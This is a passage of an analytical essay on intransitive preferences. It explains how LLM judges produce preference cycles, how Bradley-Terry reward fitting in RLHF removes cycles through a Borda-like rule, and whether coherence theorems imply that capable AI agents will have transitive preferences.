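Developers also use language models to compare responses, because this is cheaper than hiring people, and there are plenty of measurements of these models' judgements. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers to the same instructions. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. They did this for four sets of three competing models, chosen so that some sets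 were closer in quality than others.

GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive for 4.0% of instructions when the competitors differed clearly and 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% in all four sets, close to the 25% that coin flips would give. Swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts for over 96% of instructions, so most of its cycles look like noise and bias towards one position. By the formula given earlier, a judge with a consistent ranking would match GPT-4-Turbo's rates if it erred in only about 4% to 9% of comparisons.

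Position bias doesn't explain all the cycles, because GPT-4-Turbo also produced some on instructions where the order of the answers never changed its verdict. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies hidden criteria that work like rock, paper, scissors when answers are close in quality. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more non-transitive verdicts. This could mean that the judge weighed different factors in different comparisons, but testing this would require examining its reasons.

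When the researchers averaged over all the instructions, they found no outright cycle among 20 competing models. Averaging hid the cycles in the individual verdicts, the reverse of Condorcet's Paradox, where combining individual preferences creates cycles.

The rate can also vary widely between documents. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four judges on eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one three-way cycle. On the worst document, 17 of Mistral Small's 56 triples (30.4%) were cyclic. That is more than the 14 that coin flips would produce on average, and the maximum for eight items is 20. These judges are all older than today's leading models, whose rates may differ.

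According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), earlier research also found more non-transitivity among items of similar quality. Noise would produce this pattern, since close comparisons are easier to get wrong. The pattern is also consistent with a rule like Tversky's, where one factor decides the close comparisons and another decides the rest. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that noise around a single ranking does not fully explain language models' own preferences.

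Some developers filter out cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats them mainly as a sign of unreliable judgements and reports that filtering works well in practice. It also acknowledges that preferences over several attributes can be genuinely intransitive, and suggests checking whether several judges agree or whether the same pattern recurs across samples. Without such a check, filtering human comparisons of A, A+ and B would discard considered judgements as errors.

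## How fitting a scalar reward removes cycles

Reward fitting treats a cycle the same way whether it comes from one person or a group, because the usual method uses only the share of comparisons that each option wins. The fitted rewards always give a consistent ranking. The panel imagined earlier can illustrate how fitting removes a cycle. In that panel, 80% of members judged A better than B, 70% judged B better than A+, and 60% judged A+ better than A.

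### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a developer trains a language model on the panel's comparisons so that it will recommend one of the three outcomes. Halpern and colleagues describe the standard method, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not the annotator's reasons.

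The developer then fits a scalar reward r to these records, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, the chance that an annotator prefers X to Y depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y)))).

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a difference of 0.41 gives the higher-scored option a 60% chance, and a difference of 1.39 gives it an 80% chance. This is the Luce formula from the previous section, with each weight λ written as e^r. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the developer minimizes the average loss.

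In practice, the reward is a neural network, which can also score responses that nobody compared. To show the effect on cycles more simply, suppose for now that each outcome can have any score and that the developer knows the panel's shares exactly.

The last step trains the language model, or policy, which gives each possible response a probability. Training raises the expected reward but penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. If training finds the exact optimum, it multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β shifts more probability to high-reward responses.

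### The cycle sum

If the share of annotators who prefer X to Y is p, the log-odds of that preference are ln(p/(1 − p)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal r(X) − r(Y). Adding them up around the loop gives

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(A+)] + [r(A+) − r(A)] = 0,

because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The cycle sum, which is the sum of the log-odds around a loop, is therefore zero for any scores whatever. The panel's cycle sum is

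ln(0.8/0.2) + ln(0.7/0.3) + ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(4 × 7/3 × 3/2) = ln 14 ≈ 2.64.

So no scores reproduce the three shares. Whatever scores the developer chooses, the errors in the three log-odds add up to 2.64, which means at least one error must be 0.88 or more. An error of that size would turn an actual share of 71% into a predicted 50%.

A majority cycle always has a nonzero cycle sum, because all three log-odds have the same sign, but a nonzero sum doesn't always indicate a majority cycle. Suppose that 60% of the panel had preferred A to A+. The majorities would then form the ranking A, B, A+, which a utility function can represent. But given the other two shares, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that 90% prefer A to A+, and the cycle sum would be 1.83. The model can therefore fit poorly because of the sizes of the majorities, even when they form a consistent ranking.

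Chance can also make a cycle sum differ from zero. With 100 comparisons of each pair, random variation would typically move the panel's sum by about 0.4, which is small next to 2.64. But a developer needs many comparisons of each pair in the loop to calculate a cycle sum, and feedback data usually cover only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

### The best available scores

Suppose the three pairs appear equally often. At the best-fitting scores, no small change to any one score improves the fit. Halpern and colleagues derive from this that each option's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number.

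If we count each pair once, A wins 0.8 of a comparison against B and 0.4 against A+, for a total of 1.2. B wins 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, and A+ wins 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. B and A+ have the same total, so they must get the same score, which we can set to 0. The model then gives A the same chance of winning each of its comparisons. That chance must be 60% for A's total to be 1.2, so A's score is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

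| Judgement | Panel | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A better than B | 80% | 60% |
| B better than A+ | 70% | 50% |
| A+ better than A | 60% | 40% |

The fit lowers each share by exactly 20 percentage points, which weakens the first judgement, turns the second into a tie and reverses the third. The drops are equal because of the condition on wins. If the model gives A too few wins against B, it must give A equally many extra wins against A+. A+ then has too few wins against A, so the model must give it the same number of extra wins against B. With equal sampling, every judgement in a three-way cycle therefore loses the same number of percentage points, and the smallest majority is the first to be reversed.

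A developer who looks only at the scores would think the panel was nearly indifferent. Predicting 50% for every comparison gives an average loss of 0.693, and predicting the panel's actual shares gives 0.595, the lowest possible. The fitted scores give 0.680, achieving only about 14% of the possible improvement. Annotators answering almost at random would also produce a high loss and scores close together. To tell that case from the panel's, the developer has to compare the predicted and actual shares pair by pair.

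Training the policy can then hide how weak the fitted preference is. If the language model starts out equally likely to recommend each outcome, and β is 1, it ends up recommending A 43% of the time and the other two 29% each. With β at 10, it recommends A 97% of the time, although 60% of the panel prefer A+ to A. Kim and colleagues describe the extreme case, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Even a bare majority then produces a policy that always chooses the same option.

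### The voting rule inside the fit

The scores follow a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, which gives each candidate points according to its place in every voter's ranking. For pairwise data, an option's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that if both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution and every response can have any score, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put the responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores. This follows from the condition on wins, because a response with a higher Bradley-Terry score has a higher predicted chance of beating a random alternative, and at the best fit this chance equals its Borda score.

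The result is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition on wins to Ernst Zermelo. They credit *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, with restating the theorem for RLHF.

Borda's rule favours options that do fairly well against all the others. A wins in the running example because it beats B by a lot and loses to A+ by a little. This is a reasonable way to settle a disagreement among voters, since it takes the size of each majority into account, but it is harder to justify for one person whose judgements cycle. If the shares came from one person answering each question many times, they would show how reliably the person gave each answer, and the most reliable answer may not be about the most important difference.

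Some developers assume that the minority's answers are noise and replace the shares with majority labels before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A, A+ and B win the same number, so the reward cannot rank them, even though each judgement had a clear majority.

### How sampling decides what the fit discards

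If the developer never shows annotators A next to B, the remaining data contain no loop, so the scores can fit them exactly. If A scores 0, A+ scores ln 1.5, or 0.41, because 60% prefer it to A. B scores ln(7/3) more than A+, for a total of 1.25. The model therefore ranks B highest and predicts that 78% would prefer it to A, when only 20% do.

Leaving out either of the other pairs gives a different winner.

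| Pair left out | Fitted order, best first | Prediction for that pair | Panel's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B, A+, A | 78% prefer B to A | 20% |
| B and A+ | A+, A, B | 86% prefer A+ to B | 30% |
| A+ and A | A, B, A+ | 90% prefer A to A+ | 40% |

These are the same three orders that followed earlier from adding up welfare, from always discounting the second ten people, and from taking the average. So a developer could end up with any of the three views without having considered population ethics. Each fit is perfect on the data it uses, so the loss would not reveal the conflict, and the developer would have to collect the missing comparison to find it.

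The pair doesn't have to be missing altogether. If A and B appear together in exactly a fifth of the comparisons, and the other two pairs share the rest equally, A and B receive the same score. If they appear together less often, B ranks first. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help, because it only makes the estimates more precise.

Duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose the developer draws both responses at random from a list with one description of A, one of B and three differently worded descriptions of A+. Because A+ has more descriptions, a random opponent is usually A+, which B beats and A doesn't. B therefore gets the highest Borda score, 0.56, compared with 0.50 for A and 0.48 for A+, counting a comparison between two versions of the same outcome as a tie.

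Language models often generate many versions of the same answer, so developers can easily add such duplicates by accident. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and others that standard Bradley-Terry fitting is sensitive to near-duplicates. They also report a proposed remedy, which gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. The developer still has to decide which responses count as similar. For the list above, treating the three descriptions as one outcome would restore equal weights and put A first again. Equal weighting is easy to defend as a neutral convention, but it isn't evidence that A is better than the others.

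### A transitive part and a cyclic part

One can also separate what the scores keep from what they discard. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, apply a theorem from game theory to the log-odds of preference. It divides them, in exactly one way, into two parts:

- **A transitive part:** the difference between two scores, one for each response.
- **A cyclic part:** whatever remains, which averages to zero for each response across all the alternatives.

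For a finite set of equally weighted options, each option's score is its average log-odds against all of them, counting its log-odds against itself as zero. This gives A a score of 0.33, A+ a score of −0.15 and B a score of −0.18. The panel's log-odds then divide as follows.

| Judgement | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better than B | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| B better than A+ | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
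| A+ better than A | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 |

The transitive column adds up to zero, as it must for any scores. The cyclic column adds up to the whole cycle sum, split equally among the judgements. Measured by sum of squares, the cyclic part makes up 83% of the panel's preferences. A scalar reward cannot represent this part, but some models add a second component to keep it, as a later section explains.

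The transitive part puts A+ slightly above B, while the Bradley-Terry fit makes them equal, because the transitive part averages log-odds and the fit averages probabilities. If we instead split the shares in the same way, measuring each from 50%, the transitive parts are 10, 0 and −10 points, and the cyclic part is 20 points for each judgement. For this panel, these transitive parts match the Bradley-Terry fit exactly.

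How much of a set of preferences counts as cyclic depends partly on whether they are measured in log-odds or probabilities. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) gives the clearest example. Preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly have no cyclic part in log-odds, but they leave a small cyclic remainder in probabilities. Such a remainder is therefore not evidence that anyone's judgements are cyclic.

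To measure how far a set of preferences is from fitting any scores, Koriyama and Liang take the largest error that remains with the best possible scores. For the panel, this distance is 0.88 in log-odds, the limit derived earlier, which is more than half the size of its strongest preference (1.39). They also prove that when the distance is small, two methods that work directly with pairwise preferences give nearly the same results as RLHF with an average-preference reward, and most of the difference comes from the part of the preferences that the reward leaves out. Fitting a scalar reward therefore does little harm when the cyclic part is small, but the panel is far from that case.

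### What a richer representation changes

In practice, a reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It calculates the reward from that list, so two responses with the same embedding must receive the same reward. A better embedding lets the model tell more responses apart, and Dong and colleagues ask what happens to cycles when it does.

They compare the loss of a reward with the lowest loss that any predictions could achieve, and prove that the difference has exactly two parts:

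excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

To calculate the parts, one first averages the preference shares over responses that have the same embedding. The embedding loss is the extra loss from using these averages in place of the true shares. The agreement cost is the further loss from using the reward's predictions in place of the averages. The embedding loss is zero if every response has a different embedding, and the agreement cost is zero if all responses have the same one, because every average is then 50% and equal scores fit perfectly.

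The running example shows how loss can move from one part to the other. Suppose an embedding records only how many people exist. It distinguishes A from A+ and B but merges those two. A's average share against the merged pair is 60%, midway between its 80% against B and its 40% against A+. Scoring A 0.41 higher than the pair fits this average exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and the whole excess loss of 0.085 per comparison is embedding loss.

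Suppose a better embedding also records how welfare is distributed, so that it separates A+ from B and makes the cycle visible. The embedding loss disappears, but the best scores are still 0.41 for A and 0 for the others. The excess loss is therefore still 0.085, and all of it is now agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) × P.

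Here e is the average squared error from merging responses. P is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority exceeds 50% by at least a chosen margin δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a very lopsided majority. ℓ is the log-odds of a majority of 50% plus δ. The bound applies to rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the averaged shares. As the embedding becomes richer, e stays the same or falls, but the lower limit on the part of the bound that comes from cycles doesn't decrease.

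The bound can be very loose. For A, A+ and B with a margin of 10 points, it guarantees an excess loss of at least 0.003. The actual excess loss is 0.057, because the theorem draws the two responses independently, so a third of the draws compare an outcome with itself. A sharper version that uses the squared cycle sum gives a bound of 0.014. Dong and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO still gives each response an implicit score, based on how much training has changed its probability, so it can't represent a cycle either.

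Their experiments use artificial data, the Jester joke dataset, the Sushi dataset, and human judgements of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench. The researchers embedded the real items with pretrained language encoders and varied the number of dimensions. With more dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, for both RLHF and DPO. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they conclude that richer representations can make a reward model worse overall.

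The movement between the two parts is convincing, but cycles alone can't explain a rise in the total loss. If a richer embedding keeps all the information in a poorer one, a reward built on it can copy the old scores, so its lowest possible loss is never higher than the poorer one's. Any rise must come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or restrictions on the reward. For the DPO results, the researchers kept the policy fixed and only averaged its implicit rewards within groups, so those scores weren't the best available for each embedding. A developer has reason to expect better representations to uncover more cycles, but not to expect a coarser one to remove the underlying problem.

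Training the embedding and the reward together does not automatically produce a good balance either. Dong and colleagues analyse a process in which each round fits a reward and then generates more of the responses that scored well. Neither part of the loss is guaranteed to fall, and the process can settle only where every response in the data has the same reward. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss rose.

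Restricting the form of the reward can also cause errors when nobody's judgements cycle. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and others that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, it can rank two responses in the opposite order to the one every annotator prefers. This holds for a broad family of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss. One set of weights has to fit every comparison, so the rest of the data can outweigh a unanimous judgement. This can't happen when each response has its own freely fitted score.

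### From pairs to large menus

Annotators usually compare two responses at a time, but a trained policy chooses from an enormous number of possible responses. Using a reward that gives each response the same score whatever the alternatives means assuming that the pairwise verdicts still hold in the larger set. That assumption may be false if values depend on which responses are available.

One version of the quarter-weight rule discounts the welfare of people missing from at least one option on the menu. If someone applies this version without error, each outcome wins one pairwise comparison and loses one, so the fitted scores are equal and the policy gets the same reward for all three. But when all three outcomes are available, the same person ranks A+ first, A second and B last. The pairwise data don't contain this ranking, however many times the developer repeats the questions.

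Asking annotators to rank several responses together gives different information from asking them to compare pairs. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often convert such rankings into pairs before fitting a reward. For the person above, the conversion would record A+ as better than B, although they judge B better when only those two are available. Since one person's ranking can't contain a cycle, a developer who collects rankings may remove cycles before the fitting begins.

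The choice of options in the training data also matters when all the comparisons are in pairs. If the developer fits a reward to comparisons of A and A+ alone, A+ scores higher, because 60% prefer it. If the data also includes B, A scores higher, because it does much better than A+ against B. The fitted reward satisfies the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, because the difference between two scores is the same on every menu. But the fitting procedure violates it, because adding a third option to the data can change which of the first two scores higher.

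*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) demonstrates this reversal in policies trained on artificial preferences over options labelled R, B and G. When the data included only R and B, RLHF produced a policy that almost always chose B, the majority's favourite. When the data also included G, the policy almost always chose R. Policies trained with a method that doesn't fit scores chose B nearly every time in both cases. The data were built to show the problem, so the experiment doesn't establish how often it happens with real annotators.

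A stricter version of the principle concerns choice probabilities. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) defines independence as the requirement that the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options be the same on every menu that contains both. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to larger menus has this property because it makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^r, where r is the option's reward.

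Their example is a model guessing someone's favourite pet. Half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get 50%. Adding "feline" as a third answer should leave "dog" at 50% and split the other 50% between "cat" and "feline". But if all three answers have equal scores, the model gives each a third. People's choices between pieces of text therefore violate the stricter principle whenever some of the options mean nearly the same thing.

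Fitting a scalar reward causes serious errors when annotators choose from more than two responses. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one type of response and 40% prefer another, and each menu contains two responses of the first type and one of the second. The first group splits its choices evenly, so the three responses get 30%, 30% and 40%. A reward fitted to these shares ranks the less popular type higher. If each menu contained one response of each type, the shares would be 60% and 40%, and the fitted reward would rank the types correctly.

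Xu and colleagues prove that the error doesn't require such a carefully chosen menu. Suppose the starting model produces the popular type 80% of the time and each menu contains four of its messages. With enough data, the trained policy will almost never produce the popular type unless at least 66% of people prefer it. The fit goes wrong because the starting model already produces popular messages so often. As the menus grow, the required support approaches 80%, the popular type's share of the candidates.

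They found the same effect in a reward model built on Google's small PaLM 2 XXS. The prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and the responses came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was usually brief, and GPT-4, which was usually more informative. GPT-4 also acted as the annotator, with instructions that made it choose one of its own responses about 70% of the time. When each training question offered one response from each model, the fitted reward correctly predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs. When each offered one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing. The three GPT-4 responses had split the 70%, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, less often than the single GPT-3.5 response at 30%.

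This test used one prompt and simulated annotators, though Xu and colleagues say other prompts gave similar results. They also say the flaw is not pronounced when developers fit a reward to ordinary pairs and then train a policy on it. But two other training methods fail even on pairs, because they treat a response's probability as its score. In one of their examples, 60% of people prefer the first of two types of message, which has ten messages. If the second type also has ten, the fitted policy produces the first type 60% of the time, as intended. If the second type has a hundred, this falls to 13%. Since a long answer can be worded in many more ways than a short one, such methods would tend to favour long answers.

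None of these cases involves essentially comparative values. Each simulated person in the theory has a reward for every message that doesn't depend on what else is available. The shares change with the menu because people split their choices among near-duplicates they like equally. In principle, a developer could correct for this by recognizing the duplicates or modelling the different groups.

Neither correction would work for the person who follows the quarter-weight rule. That person's choice between A+ and B depends on the menu, even though neither A nor B is a duplicate of A+. If the developer fits one reward to a mixture of the two choices, the option chosen more often scores higher.

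## What coherence theorems assume about transitivity

When people's judgements cycle, fitting a reward overrides at least one of them. A developer might accept this loss on the grounds that any sufficiently capable AI will have consistent preferences anyway. AI safety researchers have discussed an argument for that view since the late 2000s:

1. If no utility function represents an agent as maximizing expected utility, the agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.
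2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So some utility function will represent each such agent as maximizing expected utility.

A coherence theorem would prove the first premise. Levine (2026) gives a version of the argument in *Math for AI Safety*. An agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade around a cycle and end up poorer, so competition may select for agents that look like maximizers, even if nobody designed them that way. Levine adds that reinforcement learning encodes an objective explicitly in its reward, though the trained agent often doesn't adopt that reward as its own goal.

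The coherence argument is about how agents fare when they trade. Most of the theorems people cite to support it are not about trading, and they tend to assume transitivity.

### Where transitivity enters

| Theorem | Starting point | Result | Role of transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries with known chances | A utility function | Premise |
| Savage | Preferences over actions with uncertain results | A utility function and probabilities | Premise |
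| Complete class theorem | A utility for every policy in every circumstance | Probabilities that make an undominated policy the best | Built into the utilities |
| De Finetti | Stated probabilities and bets for money | Consistent probabilities, if no set of bets guarantees a loss | None, since the theorem concerns beliefs |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four premises: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when

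Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the chance that L gives to outcome ω. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries this way satisfies the four axioms. So cyclic judgements rule out such a function, but it doesn't follow that someone who holds them will lose anything, because neither the axioms nor the conclusion mentions trades or losses.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. Savage takes someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than if it snows to think rain is more likely. Transitivity is again a premise, since his first axiom is that preferences over actions are complete and transitive. The axiom allows such comparisons to be placed on one scale of probability.

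The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, is about dominated strategies. Suppose there are two possible circumstances, and four policies have these utilities.

| Policy | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 4 |
| R | 3 | 3 |
| S | 1 | 1 |

Tossing a coin between P and Q gives an average of 2 in either circumstance, so it dominates S. Nothing dominates R, and if rain has a probability of one half, R has the highest expected utility. In a finite case like this one, where agents can choose at random between policies, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities in which every circumstance has a probability above zero.

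But the theorem yields only the probabilities and takes the utilities as given. If the policies led to A, A+ and B, someone would have to give each outcome a number before the theorem could apply, and no such numbers can represent a person's cyclic judgements.

De Finetti's theorem is also about exploitation. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. The bets cost $1.20 together and exactly one pays, so the person is sure to lose 20 cents. De Finetti proved that a person is safe from such guaranteed losses if and only if their stated probabilities fit the laws of probability. The theorem requires consistent beliefs about which outcomes will occur, but it doesn't require the person to rank those outcomes consistently.

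### A theorem that claims to do without transitivity

In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) generalize de Finetti's work to preferences and state that their theory does not require transitivity. They replace the usual axioms with a single coherence condition on gambles, each of which has a numerical payoff in every possible state of the world. Finding gamble f at least as good as gamble g means being willing to give up g for f.

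Suppose a person is willing to make several such exchanges, giving up g₁ for f₁, g₂ for f₂, and so on. The person is incoherent if, for some positive multipliers c₁, c₂, …,

c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … ≥ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

in every state, and at least one of the preferences is strict. In other words, the person has given up at least as much as they received, though at least one exchange was supposed to be an improvement. The person is also incoherent if the total given up exceeds the total received by some chosen standard, such as a fixed amount in every state.

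If we treat A, B and A+ as gambles, we can apply the condition to the cycle. The person gives up B for A, A+ for B, and A for A+. With every multiplier equal to 1, the total given up, B + A+ + A, equals the total received, A + B + A+. Since all three preferences are strict, the person is incoherent. The same calculation rules out strict cycles of any length. So although transitivity is not an axiom of the theory, the coherence condition implies the consequence of transitivity that matters most for this example.

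The calculation works because the value of the A that the person receives in the first exchange cancels the value of the A that they give up in the third. On the Essentially Comparative View, A may have one value when compared with B and another when compared with A+, so a defender of that view has no reason to accept that the two values cancel.

The condition does allow someone to prefer A to B and B to A+ without ranking A against A+, provided that A+ doesn't pay at least as much as A in every state. This gap violates transitivity without creating a cycle. But Pedersen and Alexander prove that any coherent set of preferences has a complete and coherent extension, and in this case every such extension must rank A above A+.

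The theorem also assumes that the payoffs of the gambles are already on a linear utility scale that someone has "determined in advance". Applying it to A, A+ and B requires first placing all three on that scale, which settles their order before the coherence condition comes in.

The theory does relax the requirements on the numbers that can measure value. Pedersen and Alexander allow numbers that are infinitely small compared with others. On such a scale, two years of torture could be worse than any duration of very mild pain, as Temkin's Second Standard View requires. But these numbers still form a single order, so the scale would have to reverse the ranking for at least one of the 44 steps between the torture and the mild pain.

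### Thornley's claim that there are no coherence theorems

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the theorems that AI safety researchers usually cite and concluded that there are no coherence theorems, because none of those cited proves that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless some utility function represents it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention dominated strategies, de Finetti's is about beliefs, and the complete class theorem assumes completeness and transitivity. Money-pump arguments are meant to defend the axioms by describing a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off for certain. But they rely on assumptions about how agents behave, so Thornley doesn't count their conclusions as theorems.

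Thornley's main example is about completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, and still can't when a dollar is added to the egg. The agent might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent would then keep the album, which it can do because it doesn't prefer the egg. Thornley shows that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided the agent knows in advance which trades are coming, can reason backwards from the last one, and has transitive strict preferences.

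The last proviso excludes the values at issue here. If an agent with the cycle turns down A, it can no longer choose B. If it turns down B, it can't choose A+, and if it turns down A+, it can't choose A. Once it has turned down all three outcomes, the rule forbids it from choosing any of them. Thornley's defence therefore works for a ranking with gaps but not for a cycle.

Critics replied that the proof was easy to complete. They said a money pump would rule out cycles, a trader could swap unranked options in whichever direction was profitable, and the complete class theorem would supply the remaining steps. Thornley answered that ruling out cycles does not establish transitivity, because a ranking without cycles can still lack a preference that transitivity requires. He added that his rule stops the trader from exploiting these missing preferences.

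Other critics accepted this but doubted that it mattered. They thought the theorems and money pumps together strongly suggest that the agents worth worrying about are close to expected utility maximizers, since an agent with a single gap behaves almost exactly like one. Thornley agreed about a single gap, but noted that an agent with many gaps might behave quite differently. He also granted that the most powerful agent people could build without understanding precisely how it works might well be close to a maximizer. He mainly disputed the claim that a powerful agent that isn't a maximizer at first will later become one.

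In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell published a toy coherence theorem that makes the idea of incoherence more precise. In their setting, an agent moves from state to state, every action has only one possible result, and only the final state has value. They show that some policies can't be optimal unless all final states are equally valuable. For instance, if an agent can reach every state from every other but always stays where it is, its policy is optimal only if each state is at least as valuable as all the others.

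The same reasoning applies to the running example. Suppose an agent faces each pair in turn and chooses A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A. For these choices to be optimal, u(A) must be at least u(B), u(B) at least u(A+), and u(A+) at least u(A), so all three values are equal. The theorem avoids the problem of utility functions that fit any behaviour because it assigns value to final states and not to menus or histories. But this restricts it to values that give each final state one number. The theorem shows that the agent's choices don't fit a nontrivial ranking of final states, which someone with comparative values would readily accept.

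### Coherence as an incentive

Katja Grace's 2021 article for AI Impacts defends a weaker version of the argument, in which coherence only has to become more likely, not inevitable. She describes three ways this could happen: an agent may have a reason to correct its own preferences, the people or processes that create agents may favour coherent ones, and coherent agents may do better in competition.

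In one of her examples, an assistant offers $5 a week for a gym membership, then agrees to pay $7 for one that includes morning classes. It then saves $1 by accepting a deal that limits it to evenings. It now pays $6, apparently for less than it could have had for $5. Some utility function fits this sequence of purchases. But if the assistant wants both better gym access and more money, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change.

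Grace expects an agent that reforms its preferences to end up much as it was, but less conflicted. If it was indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it might settle on twelve. That makes sense for a vague exchange rate, but A, A+ and B have no obvious midpoint. Three orders each keep two of the three judgements, so changing as little as possible doesn't determine which order the agent should adopt.

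She also leaves open whether a genuinely incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards. Such a creature may have only criteria for particular choices, such as "given X and Y, choose X" and "given Y and Z, choose Y", which imply nothing about the choice between X and Z. This fairly describes someone whose standards change with the comparison. The pressure on that person to reform then depends on whether they also have a stable preference, such as for keeping money, that choosing in a cycle frustrates.

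Grace doesn't claim that this pressure always makes an agent coherent. Humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and how quickly an AI changes would depend on what it would have to give up to change.

### Two questions about transitivity

Even if the pressure does make an AI's own preferences transitive, that would not directly show that the values the AI was meant to serve are transitive.

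Suppose an AI assistant works for a client who follows the quarter-weight rule. The assistant cares only about matching the client's judgement of the options at hand, so it values a match at 1 and a mismatch at 0. Its own preferences are complete and transitive, but it recommends A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A because those are the client's judgements. A trader might exploit the client, but the assistant would still meet its own standards.

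Another assistant might rank outcomes by total welfare. Its preferences would also be consistent, but it would misrepresent the client's judgement of A against B. Both assistants' own preferences would pass an outside test of coherence equally well, although only one assistant serves the client's values.

A theorem that assumes transitive preferences can't show that the values behind them were transitive. Similarly, the consistency of a system trained on a fitted reward may come from the fitting, so a developer can't use it as evidence that the annotators' judgements were consistent.

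This distinction matters in practice because some current systems ask a language model to turn a person's description of what they want into scores or comparisons, then act on the results. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes an audit that keeps the description fixed and checks whether the model's answers fit a single utility in dollars for each item. The paper treats a failure as evidence against any such shared utility, but warns that passing doesn't establish that the answers are faithful to the person. Conversely, if the person's values are essentially comparative, even a perfectly faithful model could fail the audit.

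### Language models' own preferences

Researchers have begun to measure whether language models have transitive preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They made each model choose between two descriptions at a time. They presented each pair in both orders, asked each question ten times in most experiments, and combined the answers into a probability that the model would choose one description over the other.

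The researchers drew random groups of three outcomes and calculated the probability that the preferences within a group formed a cycle. This probability fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. They also fitted a utility function that gives each outcome an average value and a spread around it. The function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

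This is good evidence that a single ranking describes most of these models' choices between assorted outcomes, but weaker evidence about the kind of cycle at issue here. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so even if only 1% formed cycles, there would be about 207,000 cycles. Most random groups of three would also contain unrelated outcomes, and few would resemble A, A+ and B, where some people exist in one outcome but not another.

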